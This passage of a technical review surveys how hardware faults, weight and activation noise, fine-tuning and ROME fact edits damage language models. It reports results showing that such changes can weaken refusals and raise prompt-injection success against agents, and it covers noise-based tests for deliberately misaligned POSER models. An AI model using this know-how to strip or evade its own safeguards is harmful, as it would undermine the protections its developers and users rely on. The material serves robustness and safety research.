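Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, injected faults at a lower level, into the instructions a graphics processor executes. They ran each of six models, the largest with 3.2 billion weights, 4,000 times with one to eight faults per run. On average, a single fault left the output unchanged in 78.3% of runs. In the other 21.7%, the program crashed or at least one token (a word or piece of a word) changed. With eight faults, 85.6% of runs crashed or produced a changed output. If each fault independently had a 21.7% chance of causing a crash or change, the figure would be 1 − 0.783⁸ = 85.9%, so the damage seems to come mostly from individual faults rather than from combinations of them.

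The 21.7% isn't comparable with Liu and Chen's failure rates, because a single changed token may be harmless and an operator will at least notice a crash. The silent errors, where the program finishes normally but the output is wrong, again clustered at the top exponent bit. Flipping that bit caused a silent error in about 24% of runs of the GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 models, compared with less than 1% for the low-order bits.

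### Damaged models as agents

Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, tested newer and larger models, with 27 to 30 billion weights, as agents, which call software tools and use the results to decide what to do next. Error-correcting memory can repair a single flipped bit, so they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight and left the damage in place for the whole task. They ran the agents 6,814 times on 218 tasks, with faults in over 4,300 of those runs.

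The worst visible failure was a "token storm", in which the model repeats one token until it reaches the length limit. In AgentDojo, a test with several rounds of tool use, this happened in 11.3% of damaged runs for Qwen3.6-27B, 4.8% for Granite4.1-30B and 1.3% for Qwen3.8-27B. None of these runs completed the task. In a 16-bit format, two random flips hit the top exponent bit 12.5% of the time. That could account for the rate in Qwen3.6-27B, but would not by itself explain the lower rates in the other two models.

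Agents repaired between 3% and 26% of their malformed tool calls, for example by noticing that nothing had changed and trying again. It is unclear how many of these errors the faults caused. Qwen3.8-27B had a malformed-call rate of 61.4%, but that figure covers only damaged runs, and the undamaged model may often make the same mistakes.

Rare failures also accounted for most of the increase in output length. On a set of household-control tasks, Qwen3.6-27B's success rate fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%, but its mean output grew by 51%. Across all three tests, mean output grew by 38%, and runs with token storms produced 96% of the extra text. Median output grew by 4% to 17%, depending on the test.

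The average effect of random faults hid one fault that made an agent easier to attack. Attackers can plant instructions in the material an agent reads, such as a message or a web page. Averaged over random faults, the share of these attacks that succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B hardly moved, from 32.7% to 32.5%. Rubey and colleagues then repeated the whole test with a fault that had let one attack through. Attack success rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% on the tasks that took place in the chat program Slack. The agent completed 58% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 56% without the fault. Because they chose this fault for its effect, the result shows that such faults exist but not how common they are.

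The designs differ too much to yield one overall failure rate.

| Study | What the faults hit | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Chen | Stored 8-bit weights, 0.9 to 15.7 million flips per run | 1,000 for each of four models | Perplexity above 100 in 0.1% to 3.4% |
| Rubey and colleagues | One stored weight, two flips | Over 4,300 with faults, three models | Token storms in 1.3% to 11.3% of AgentDojo runs |
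| Chai and colleagues | Processor instructions, one to eight faults | 4,000 for each of six models | One fault: no effect in 78.3%, crash or changed output in 21.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | A stored weight or an intermediate result, one flip | Ten per question, three models | Mean accuracy down by up to 5 points, no failure rate |
| Wen and colleagues | Stored weights, at error rates from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ | Ten per setting | Types of faulty answer, no failure rate |

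### Noise on every weight

Gaussian (normally distributed) noise should cause fewer sudden collapses than bit flips, and smaller differences between seeds. A bit flip can change one weight enormously, whereas Gaussian noise changes every weight a little and the errors largely cancel. If the error in each weight has standard deviation σ, the error in each of the layer's outputs has standard deviation σ × ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the norm of the layer's input. With σ = 0.003 and activations like those around channel 706, that is about 0.02, compared with 7.7 for the flipped bit.

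In a 2026 experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Badkur and Dak found that refusals of harmful requests varied much more between seeds than abilities did. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 67.6% for refusals and below 13% for abilities.

This ratio grows as the mean shrinks, so it can exaggerate the contrast if the noise had already removed most refusals. A coefficient of 67.6% could mean a spread of 34 points around a mean refusal rate of 50%, with some copies keeping most of their safeguards and others losing nearly all of them. It could also mean a spread of 3.4 points around a mean of 5%, in which case almost every copy would be unsafe.

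Noise damaged some abilities more than others. At σ = 0.2 on Badkur and Dak's scale, the model kept 82.2% of its score for following instructions but only 45.1% of its score on school maths. The measured damage also depended on the scoring method. After heavy noise in a single attention layer, the model kept 47.4% of its score on a multiple-choice test when Badkur and Dak compared the probabilities of the options, though even that result may be little better than guessing. When the model had to write its answers, it kept 4.4%, and the scoring program could not extract an answer from 93.1% of the texts.

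Adding noise to a model's activations can also weaken its safeguards, even when the weights are unchanged. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani, Eskandari Miandoab and Scheutz (2025) added Gaussian noise to the activations of several open models, including Llama and Gemma, and the rate of harmful answers rose by up to 30%.

### Random changes that help

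Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, studied how often Gaussian noise in the weights makes a model better. For a test score s, they define the solution density as

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

the probability that a random change ε raises the score by at least m. This is a tail probability for the good end of the distribution. The corresponding tail risk is the probability that the score falls by at least m. With σ = 0.005, the solution density rose steadily with size in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and on some tasks most random changes improved the score.

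The gains tended to come with losses on other tasks. Gan and Isola scored 500 perturbed copies on seven tasks, including maths, programming, chemistry and story writing, and ranked the copies on each. A copy near the top for one task was often near the bottom for another, and the rankings agreed less in larger models. These differences fit poorly with the idea that random directions all behave alike.

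Their explanation is that pre-training is a compromise between many tasks, so the resulting weights may not be the best nearby weights for any one of them. They reproduced the effect in a tiny network that predicts how a curve continues. When they trained it on several kinds of curve, random changes to its weights produced a variety of continuations. A network trained only on straight lines already predicted lines almost perfectly, and random changes brought no further gain.

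Some of the gains come only from formatting. When Gan and Isola selected the best 50 of 3,000 perturbed copies of Qwen2.5-3B and let them vote, accuracy on school maths problems reached 86.7%. The vote corrected a wrong answer on 12.3% of the problems. On another 19.0%, the original model had already found the right number but had written it in a format the checker rejected. Some of the losses in the bad tail may likewise be correct answers in the wrong format. None of the seven tasks measured refusals, so the study didn't test whether a copy that improves at maths also loses safeguards.

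### Frontier models

The largest model in any of these experiments has about 42 billion weights. The researchers could damage the models only because the weights are public. The developers of the most capable models keep those models' weights private, so outsiders can't run the same tests.

Extrapolating from smaller models doesn't work well either, because the trends with size conflict. Chai and colleagues found that the larger of two models in the same family failed less often. Wen and colleagues found that some larger models started to degrade at lower error rates than smaller ones. In Liu and Chen's trials, Qwen2.5-7B had 18 times as many flipped bits as Qwen2.5-0.5B and failed 17 times as often, roughly in proportion. But the two Llama models failed equally often, even though one had nearly seven times as many flips.

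The harm from random faults also depends on the model's architecture. Huang and colleagues tested a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each word. Weight faults lowered its score on science questions by 0.7 points, compared with 1.4 for a smaller ordinary model from the same series, because many faults hit parts that were not in use. But a single error in the router, the component that chooses which parts to use, can severely damage performance. The router holds less than 0.1% of the weights, so random faults seldom hit it.

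Outsiders generally don't know a private model's number format, memory protection or number of weights, so they can't calculate how many dangerous flips to expect.

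## Does a model that withstands random noise also withstand fine-tuning?

A model that withstands random noise does not necessarily withstand fine-tuning, because the two move the weights in different directions. Models that tolerate noise better tend to forget less during fine-tuning, but a model can withstand a large random change to its weights and still lose its safeguards after a much smaller change in a harmful direction.

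Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared these directions systematically in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*. This was the first version of *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

### Three kinds of direction

In this account, a model's weights lie in nested basins. Pre-training creates a wide basin within which the model keeps its basic abilities. Later training creates smaller basins inside it for specific abilities such as maths, coding and safety. A model performs almost the same anywhere inside a basin but loses the corresponding ability outside it.

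How far the weights can move before that happens depends on the direction. Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of direction, using weight changes of the same norm so that differences in the results would come from direction rather than size.

- **Most-case directions** are random draws from a normal distribution, meant to represent most of the possible directions. Safety and other test scores stayed nearly level up to a certain distance and then collapsed.
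- **Worst-case directions** are chosen to do as much damage as possible. Along these there was no wide basin.
- **Fine-tuning directions** run from the original weights to those of a fine-tuned model. Harmful fine-tuning moved the weights almost along a worst-case direction, so the model deteriorated quickly. For benign fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues argue that earlier abilities should survive as long as the weights stay inside the basin.

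### What a test of random directions leaves open

The claim that most directions are harmless rests on a statistical test with 100,000 random samples. Chen and colleagues count the independent samples that leave the safety score intact, then use the binomial distribution to calculate a lower limit on the share of all directions that do. For Qwen2.5-7B, they conclude with 99% confidence that this share is over 90% at a noise level of 0.01 and over 65% at 0.02.

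With so many samples, chance matters little, and about 90.2% of the draws have to pass to put the lower limit at 90%. A larger limitation is that up to 10% of directions could still fail, and a count of passes and failures doesn't show how badly. The model might refuse slightly less often in those directions, or stop refusing altogether. Of the single edits tried on GPT-J, 0.4% wrecked the model, so a model could pass this test even if such failures were 25 times as common.

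The noise level is also uncertain, because the paper gives σ inconsistently as 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03. In its table of scores, safety is unchanged only up to σ = 0.001, and the coding score falls to zero by 0.006. These scores are hard to reconcile with a safety score that survives noise of 0.01 in most directions. If the two scales are the same, a model could pass the safety test after losing the ability to write code, when it would no longer be worth releasing.

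Other models may be less robust. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that adding noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct consistently raised the success rate of attacks on its safeguards, as did quantization and adding noise to the activations.

### Why noise rarely follows a harmful direction

Noise with standard deviation σ on each of d weights has a length of about σ√d. For seven billion weights and σ = 0.003, that is about 251. The length varies little between draws, with a standard deviation of about 0.002.

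Now fix one direction in advance, given by a vector u of length one. The noise moves the model along u by

u₁ε₁ + u₂ε₂ + … + u_dε_d.

This sum is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, because the squares of u's entries add up to one. A change of length 251 therefore typically moves the model only about 0.003 in the chosen direction, and the rest of the change is spread over all the other directions.

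Suppose moving the weights by 0.25 along u would remove the model's safeguards. The probability that random noise would move them that far along u is below 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰, because 0.25 is 83 standard deviations from the noise's mean. Training can easily move the weights that far, because each step follows the gradient and the steps add up. An update of this size is realistic, since Chen and colleagues report 0.25 as one of their norms for fine-tuning.

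The calculation assumes a single harmful direction. If there are k harmful directions at right angles to one another, noise moves the model about σ√k within the space they span. That is about 0.09 for a thousand directions and 3 for a million. Testing with random noise can therefore detect harmful directions if they are very common, but will almost certainly miss them if they are rare.

### Average and particular curvature

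Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give a formula that puts noise and fine-tuning on the same scale. They measure forgetting as the rise in a model's loss on the kind of text used for pre-training. (The loss is the quantity that training reduces, here the logarithm of perplexity.) At the end of pre-training the loss is nearly flat in every direction, so for a small update Δ

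rise in loss ≈ ½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ,

where κ is the curvature along Δ, meaning how sharply the loss bends upwards in that direction.

For random noise, the same formula gives the expected rise, with ‖Δ‖² = σ²d and κ equal to the average curvature over all directions. A fine-tuning update can be much shorter and still do as much damage if the curvature along its direction is high enough. An update of norm r does as much damage as noise of length 251 when that curvature is (251/r)² times the average. The table applies this to distances that Chen and colleagues report.

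| Change | Norm | Curvature needed to match the noise, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning update | 0.071 | 12.5 million times |
| Fine-tuning update | 0.25 | 1 million times |
| Fine-tuning update | 3.14 | 6,400 times |
| Fine-tuning update | 152 | 2.7 times |
| Difference from the base model | 25.98 | 93 times |
| Difference from DeepSeek-Distill | 359 | 0.5 times |

Even the largest factors are possible in principle. If all the curvature were spread evenly over 1,000 of the seven billion directions, each would have seven million times the average curvature. But the formula applies only to changes small enough for the loss to follow a parabola, and it can't be used to predict where a basin ends.

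### Short updates that lose safeguards

Chen and colleagues put Qwen2.5-7B's base model, the version before instruction training, at a distance of 25.98 from the instruction-trained model. That is about a tenth of 251, the distance for noise at σ = 0.003. Yet base models generally lack the safeguards that later training adds, which is the premise of *AsFT*. A model can thus lie well within the radius at which random changes are mostly harmless and still not refuse harmful requests, because that radius describes typical directions and the direction back to the base model is not typical.

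*AsFT* defines the alignment direction as the aligned model's weights minus the base model's. Moving the weights along this direction largely preserved safety, while moving them at right angles to it could quickly destroy safety. The right angle can't fully explain this loss of safety, because almost every random direction is also nearly at right angles to the alignment direction, and Peng and colleagues found that moving the weights a considerable distance in random directions left refusals intact.

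The angles in *AsFT* don't settle the question either. The cosine between two directions is zero when they are at right angles and one when they coincide. The cosine between the alignment direction and harmful fine-tuning updates averaged 0.00063, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. *AsFT* interprets the lower figure as evidence that harmful updates are especially far from alignment. But in a model with seven billion weights, the cosine between two independent random directions should be only about 0.000012 (1/√d, where d is the number of weights). If the calculation covered all the weights at once, both averages are well above chance.

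The training results are more persuasive. After ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of new harmful requests. A penalty on movement away from the alignment direction reduced this to 4.0%, while accuracy on the intended task stayed at 84.3%. With 20% harmful examples, the penalty reduced unsafe answers from 46.8% to 6.0%. Because the penalty discourages large updates as well as certain directions, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the reduction.

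### Models that survive fine-tuning but not noise

A model can also withstand fine-tuning but not random noise. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) took the update that turns base Qwen3-0.6B into a chat assistant and replaced it with Gaussian noise of the same norm in each weight matrix.

| Model | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|
| Base model | 59.5% |
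| Base model with noise, two draws | 4.1% and 4.8% |
| Base model with the real update | 64.5% |
| Chat model with noise of the same size | 11.9% |

The gain from 59.5% to 64.5% is approximate, because the base model got eight worked examples in its prompt and the chat model got its usual chat format. This difference doesn't affect the collapse under noise, since each model was tested with the same prompt before and after noise was added.

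Real updates are also more concentrated than noise. A weight matrix's update can be split into directions of different strengths, called singular directions. When Altaf fine-tuned the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions, the strongest direction held 4.2% of the update's squared norm, compared with 0.6% for noise. Qwen3-0.6B kept working after its real update because training had chosen the directions. Concentration alone did not protect it, since an update with the same strengths but random directions still reduced its score to 5.8%.

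Different fine-tuning jobs tend to push a model in partly shared directions, in which random noise would hardly move it. Altaf measured the overlap between the 16 strongest directions in pairs of fine-tuning runs, on a scale where 1 means that they span the same space. Two runs of Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same kind of data, with different seeds and samples, overlapped by 0.26 to 0.32. Runs on different kinds of data overlapped by 0.20 to 0.22, and random directions would overlap by only 0.02 to 0.04.

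Which change looks more harmful also depends on the measure. The real update turned Qwen3-0.6B into a working assistant and the noise wrecked it, yet the update raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 18.1 to 50.1, while the noise raised it only to 33.1. Altaf attributes the larger increase to a chat model no longer predicting plain web text well.

These results may be compatible with the robustness of Qwen2.5-7B, which kept most of its safety score under noise whose norm was about ten times its distance from the base model. Qwen3-0.6B is less than a tenth of the size, and the two tests measure different abilities. Updates also ranged from 1% to 13% of the norm of the weights across the seven pairs of base and chat models that Altaf measured, so noise "as large as fine-tuning" can be mild for one model and severe for another.

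### A guarantee for very short updates

Chen and colleagues also derive a guarantee that holds in every direction, including the worst. It comes from a technique called randomized smoothing. Let s(θ) be a score between 0 and 1, where higher is better, and let g(θ) be its average over noise:

g(θ) = E[s(θ + ε)].

If this average is p for the original model, then after any update Δ of norm r

g(θ + Δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

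Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of successes and failures, in which all the failures lie beyond a flat boundary and the update points straight at it. Along that line the noise has a standard deviation of σ, so if 90% of noised models succeed, the boundary is 1.28σ from the original model. An update of norm r moves the model r/σ standard deviations closer. The length of the noise, 251, doesn't affect the result, because only the component along this line matters.

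| Norm of update, r | Guaranteed average score (p = 0.9, σ = 0.003) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 |
| 0.003 | 0.61 |
| 0.0038 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.071 | practically 0 |

The smallest fine-tuning update in Chen and colleagues' list has a norm of 0.071, 18 times that of the update that halves the score, so the guarantee is correct but useless for it. Raising the starting score to p = 0.999 hardly helps, because the guaranteed average still falls to 0.5 at a norm of 0.0093. Stronger noise would extend the range, but only if the model still works under it. To guarantee an average of 0.5 at a norm of 0.071, the model would have to score 0.9 under noise of σ = 0.055, about nine times the level at which Qwen2.5-7B's coding score had already reached zero.

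Another limitation is that the formula bounds g(θ + Δ), the average score of many noised copies of the fine-tuned model, while users normally get the fine-tuned model without noise, which scores s(θ + Δ). That score could be 0 even if the average were 0.9, because one set of weights contributes nothing to an average over a continuous range. A developer could make the guarantee apply by adding fresh noise to the weights for every request, but the noise would reduce the model's quality.

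### Does every random draw behave alike?

Chen and colleagues use a second mathematical argument, known as concentration of measure, to relate the average to individual draws. Suppose that the score never changes by more than L times the distance the weights move. L is called a Lipschitz constant. The standard inequality for Gaussian noise is then

P(|s(θ + ε) − g(θ)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t² / (2L²σ²)).

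The inequality means that large departures from the average are rare if the score can't change too steeply. The number of weights doesn't appear in it, which makes the result attractive for large models. With σ = 0.003 and L = 10, at most 0.8% of draws can differ from the average by 0.1 or more. With L = 100, the right-hand side is greater than one, so the inequality gives no information.

However, an ordinary benchmark has no Lipschitz constant. A refusal test, for example, counts each answer as either a refusal or not. When a model is on the verge of changing an answer, an arbitrarily small change in the weights can flip it, and on a test with 80 requests the score then jumps by 1/80. A Lipschitz constant L would limit the change in score to L times the size of the weight change, and no finite L can do that when the weight change is arbitrarily small and the jump is always 1/80.

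One can replace the count with the probability that the model refuses, which changes smoothly. But L must then be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere the noise might reach, and a sample of ordinary draws can't establish that. Some models collapse when a single weight is changed, which shows how steeply behaviour can change. Gan and Isola also found that random changes help on some tasks and hurt on others, which is another reason to doubt that all draws are alike.

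Knowing L would not make the smoothing guarantee useful either. The noise moves the weights by a distance of 251, so the fine-tuned model's score could differ from the noised average by as much as 251 × L. For a score between 0 and 1, this bound is informative only if L is below about 0.004. The score would then be so insensitive to the weights that short updates could do little harm anyway.

### Noise resistance as a predictor of forgetting

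Experiments support a more modest claim, that models more resistant to noise forget less on average. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small and now old language model, with an optimizer that takes account of noise in the weights. It aims for a low average loss over noised copies,

E[L(θ + ε)] ≈ L(θ) + ½σ² × (sum of curvatures),

where L(θ) now stands for the training loss and the sum runs over d directions at right angles to one another. The second term favours flat regions, so the model learns to tolerate noise. When they later fine-tuned it, it also kept more of its earlier ability than a GPT-2 trained in the usual way.

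Watts and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale, with over 80 pre-training runs and 3,500 fine-tuning experiments, using sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, then updates the original weights using the gradient computed there. With small batches of data, SAM is thought to reduce the sum of curvatures, which also determines the average damage from noise.

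Watts and colleagues pre-trained models of 60 million weights with SAM (sharpness-aware minimization) and with AdamW, the standard optimizer, then fine-tuned them on computer code until they had learned it equally well. The loss on ordinary text rose by 0.5 for the AdamW model but only 0.1 for the SAM model. The SAM models also tolerated Gaussian noise and quantization better. Their loss before fine-tuning was similar or slightly worse, so the advantage would not have shown up in ordinary base-model scores. Even among models with equal loss before fine-tuning, the loss on ordinary text rose less for the SAM models.

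The method also worked on a larger model when used only late in training. Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, already trained on four trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with SAM. This reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on maths and by 40% after 4-bit quantization, compared with the standard recipe.

Longer pre-training can make a model more sensitive to both random noise and fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that when noise of a fixed size was added at different stages of pre-training, it raised perplexity more in models that had trained on more text. Fine-tuning models with 30 million weights on maths, code or question answering showed the same pattern. At first, the base model improved faster than its sensitivity grew. Past a certain point, further pre-training left the model with higher perplexity after the change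 than it would have had with less pre-training.

Noise resistance is therefore a reasonable way to choose between versions of a model when forgetting is the concern. However, the evidence comes mostly from small models and consists of average losses on ordinary text. A model could lose its refusals, or an ability that few texts require, without much change in that loss. Even with a lower average loss, a particular fine-tuning dataset could still push the weights in a direction in which the loss rises steeply.

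### Noise as a test for hidden misalignment

If small weight changes altered a misaligned model's behaviour more easily than an honest one's, adding random noise could expose the misaligned model before anyone fine-tuned it further. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested this with a measure called local volume, which estimates the size of the region around a model's weights where models behave similarly. Its researchers picked random directions and measured how far they could move the weights along each before the model's predictions changed by a set amount. A small volume means slight changes in the weights alter behaviour.

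The researchers expected models that strategize to be more sensitive to weight noise. On POSER, a benchmark with deliberately misaligned models, the misaligned models instead changed slightly less than the aligned ones on average. Sensitivity to weight noise separated the two groups poorly, whether the researchers treated high or low sensitivity as the sign of misalignment. Adding noise to the activations separated them much better. Under strong activation noise, the misaligned models changed more than the aligned ones, as earlier work on POSER had found. This difference between weight noise and activation noise remained when the researchers restricted both to the same layer.

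Weight noise also did poorly at detecting unusual inputs. EleutherAI scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen anomaly above a randomly chosen normal case, so guessing scores 0.5. Treating a small local volume as suspicious scored 0.38 on eight datasets. On ten datasets, a refined version that compared the distances in several random directions scored 0.57, and the best method based on activations scored 0.76. EleutherAI then dropped the approach and turned to measuring how a model's behaviour changes when its training data changes.

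## Can a single factual edit break a model?

A single factual edit can break a model. The best-documented collapses come from a bug in the code for one editing method, ROME. Researchers found and fixed the bug in 2024, but long series of edits can still ruin a model, and the usual tests of editing often miss the damage.

### A layer as a store of facts

ROME is a locate-then-edit method: it changes the weights at the place where the model seems to recall a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) describe how they found that place in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to its internal representation of the subject. This lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored the original activations in one spot at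 a time. Restoring a single spot in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points.

Their explanation is that part of such a layer, the feed-forward block, works as a key-value store. The block has two weight matrices. The first produces a vector k, the key, which represents the subject. The second, W, turns the key into a value Wk, which holds what the model knows about the subject. To change a fact, ROME changes W so that the same key retrieves a new value v:

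W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- The key k is an average. ROME puts 50 short random texts before the subject, one at a time, and averages the resulting keys so that the edit also works in other contexts.
- The value v is one that makes the model give the new answer. ROME searches for it by gradient descent before it touches any weights.
- The difference v − Wk is the gap between the value the editor wants and the one the layer currently returns.
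- The matrix C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ steers the change away from the directions that ordinary keys use most.
- The denominator is a single number that sets the size of the change.

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, because the denominator cancels. For any other key q, the layer's output shifts by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

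The fraction is one for the subject itself and should be close to zero for unrelated subjects.

### What the standard tests measure

Meng and colleagues also built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts for testing editing methods. Suppose an edit is meant to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. The edited model passes the efficacy test if it gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Seattle" on the edited prompt. The paraphrase test makes the same comparison on reworded prompts. The locality test checks that the model still gives "Seattle" a higher probability than "Paris" for other subjects that really are in Seattle.

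On 2,000 edits to GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9% for efficacy, 99.1% for paraphrase and 78.9% for locality, which was 83.0% before editing. Meng and colleagues also tested 7,500 edits on GPT-2-XL. At the collapse rate that Yang and colleagues later measured, about 26 of those edits would have destroyed the model. Even if all 26 had scored zero for locality, average locality would have fallen by less than 0.3 points, which is within its margin of error of 0.7.

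The efficacy test is also lenient, because it only compares two probabilities and doesn't check what the model would write. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, let edited models answer freely and had another language model judge the answers. After a single ROME edit, a reasoning model with eight billion weights gave the new answer in only 36% of cases.

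### Thousands of separate edits

Yang and colleagues found the collapses by applying each CounterFact edit to a fresh copy of the model and measuring the edited model's perplexity on 50 sentences. They counted any perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse.

| Model | Collapses in 21,919 ROME edits | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 77 | 1 in 285 |
| GPT-J | 85 | 1 in 258 |
| Llama2-7B | 21 | 1 in 1,044 |

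These runs took about 43 days on one graphics processor, including those for three other editing methods and a second dataset. The long running time helps to explain why earlier researchers had tested samples of edits and reported averages.

A locality test covers only a handful of facts, so it can miss general damage and can also fail a model that is otherwise fine. In one of the collapses, the edit changed the maker of Motion, a piece of Apple software, to Microsoft. GPT-2-XL's locality score afterwards was perfect, but its perplexity had risen from 68 to 6,275, and its accuracy on a two-choice test of everyday physics had fallen from 71% to 55%, not far above guessing. Another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto, scored zero for locality but left perplexity and physics accuracy unchanged.

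The collapse rate depends heavily on which facts people edit. Using ROME to edit GPT-J with facts from the second dataset, ZsRE, caused no collapses. Yang and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 write new edits that resembled the dangerous ones, in which the prompt began with the subject, a single common word. Of 1,392 such edits, 469 (34%) caused GPT-2-XL to collapse, about a hundred times the rate on CounterFact. A company that edits facts about famous brands and countries could therefore face a far higher risk than one in 285.

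### The mistake in the program

The published formula uses the same key k throughout. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, discovered that the original program used two different keys. In some places it took the averaged key k, and in others the key u of the bare prompt, with no random text in front. What it computed was

W′ = W + (v − Wu)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀu).

When the edit uses one key, the denominator kᵀC⁻¹k is a kind of squared length, so it is always positive. If the edit uses two different keys, k and u, the denominator depends on how closely their directions align and can be almost zero.

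For example, let C be the identity matrix and k = (1, 0). If u = (0.9, 0.1), the denominator is 0.9 and the edit causes no problem. If u = (0.01, 1), the denominator is 0.01, so the update is about 100 times as large. The bare prompt still retrieves exactly v, because the denominator cancels when W′ multiplies u. But a prompt with key k is shifted by 100 times the intended gap. At the edited layer, the bare prompt therefore always retrieves the new fact, while the damage affects other inputs.

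Measurements from a follow-up paper, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024; later published as *The Fall of ROME*), are consistent with this. In GPT-2-XL, the denominator of the update formula averaged 9.60 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for edits that caused collapse, while the rest of the formula was only twice as large for the edits that caused collapse. These averages imply that their updates were about 500 times as large as those from ordinary edits.

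The two keys differ most when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, as in "Twitter was acquired by". GPT-2-XL processes text from left to right, so the first token's key can't reflect any earlier words, and it is unlike the keys of later tokens. First-token keys are nearly the same whatever the word. In the layer that ROME edits, they lie on average 0.58 from their common centre, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. The key from the bare prompt is one of these unusual keys, while the averaged key comes from prompts with other words before the subject.

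Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by putting random text before the dangerous prompts, so that the subject no longer came first. The keys then looked normal. Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B do not collapse after these edits because they add a special token to the start of every text, so the subject never comes first. When the researchers removed that token, these models collapsed too.

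Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, tested the rule on three new edits to GPT-2-XL. An edit about Sri Lanka, whose name opened the prompt but took up more than one token, did no harm. Neither did an edit about Germany, a single token in the middle of the prompt. An edit that put China in Antarctica, with "China" as the first word, raised perplexity 50-fold. Three hand-picked cases can't establish how often edits cause collapse. But Benz and colleagues ran ROME through EasyEdit, a widely used library of editing methods, and the collapse suggests that the faulty formula was still in use after the fault was discovered.

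### What the correction repaired

Gupta and colleagues correct this by using the averaged key everywhere. In 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, the correction made the largest updates orders of magnitude smaller and slightly improved the combined score for efficacy, paraphrase and locality, from 89.3 to 92.2. At the old rate, about 19 of those edits would have collapsed the model.

Yang and colleagues applied the same correction to the edits already known to be dangerous, and none of the 183 collapses recurred.

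| Model | Worst perplexity, original program | Worst perplexity, corrected | Edits that worked, corrected | Edits that worked with random text before the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 26,085 | 71 | 5% | 100% |
| GPT-J | 25,909 | 52 | 31% | 100% |
| Llama2-7B | 10,575 | 33 | 19% | 91% |

With the corrected program, most of these edits no longer take effect, though that is a far smaller problem than a model that can no longer write. The program stores the new value under the averaged key, but a bare prompt from a user produces the unusual first-token key, so the model gives the old answer. Putting random text before the prompt solves this in experiments, but it isn't reasonable to expect users to do that.

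The rare collapses after single edits on CounterFact were therefore a repairable fault. The 21 edits that made Llama2-7B collapse have subjects ending in a full stop, such as "Joe Garagiola Sr.", but Yang and colleagues don't know why the full stop matters. The same edits don't harm four other models, including Llama3-8B.

The correction also doesn't make editing safe in general. When Gupta and colleagues applied 5,000 edits one after another to the same copy of GPT-J, the corrected program raised final efficacy from 62% to 98%, but locality reached only 60% and general ability still declined gradually. Other methods also have problems with sequential edits. Yang and colleagues made 107 ordinary edits to Llama2-7B with each of two methods. Perplexity barely changed with ROME, from 37.25 to 37.5, but rose to 44,600 with MEND, which trains a small network to predict the weight changes.

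### A thousand edits in a row

In practice, facts keep changing, so edits accumulate. An edited model may also receive documents from a search system, and when a document conflicts with the model's stored knowledge, the model's answer can follow either one. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested whether 1,000 edits change which one a model follows on facts that were not edited.

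The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Anand selected 174 facts that it knew reliably and whose subjects did not appear in any edit. For each fact, the model saw a passage that agreed with its memory, reported a genuine update, made a false claim or made the false claim with an appeal to authority. Anand then computed a margin,

M = log P(alternative answer) − log P(remembered answer),

where both probabilities depend on the question and the passage. When the passage asserts the alternative, a positive margin means that the model follows the passage.

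A large margin in either direction should indicate high confidence, and high-confidence decisions should usually be right. To check this, Anand ranked the decisions by the size of the margin and measured the error rate on the top 10%, the top 20% and so on up to all of them. The area under the resulting error curve is the average of these error rates.

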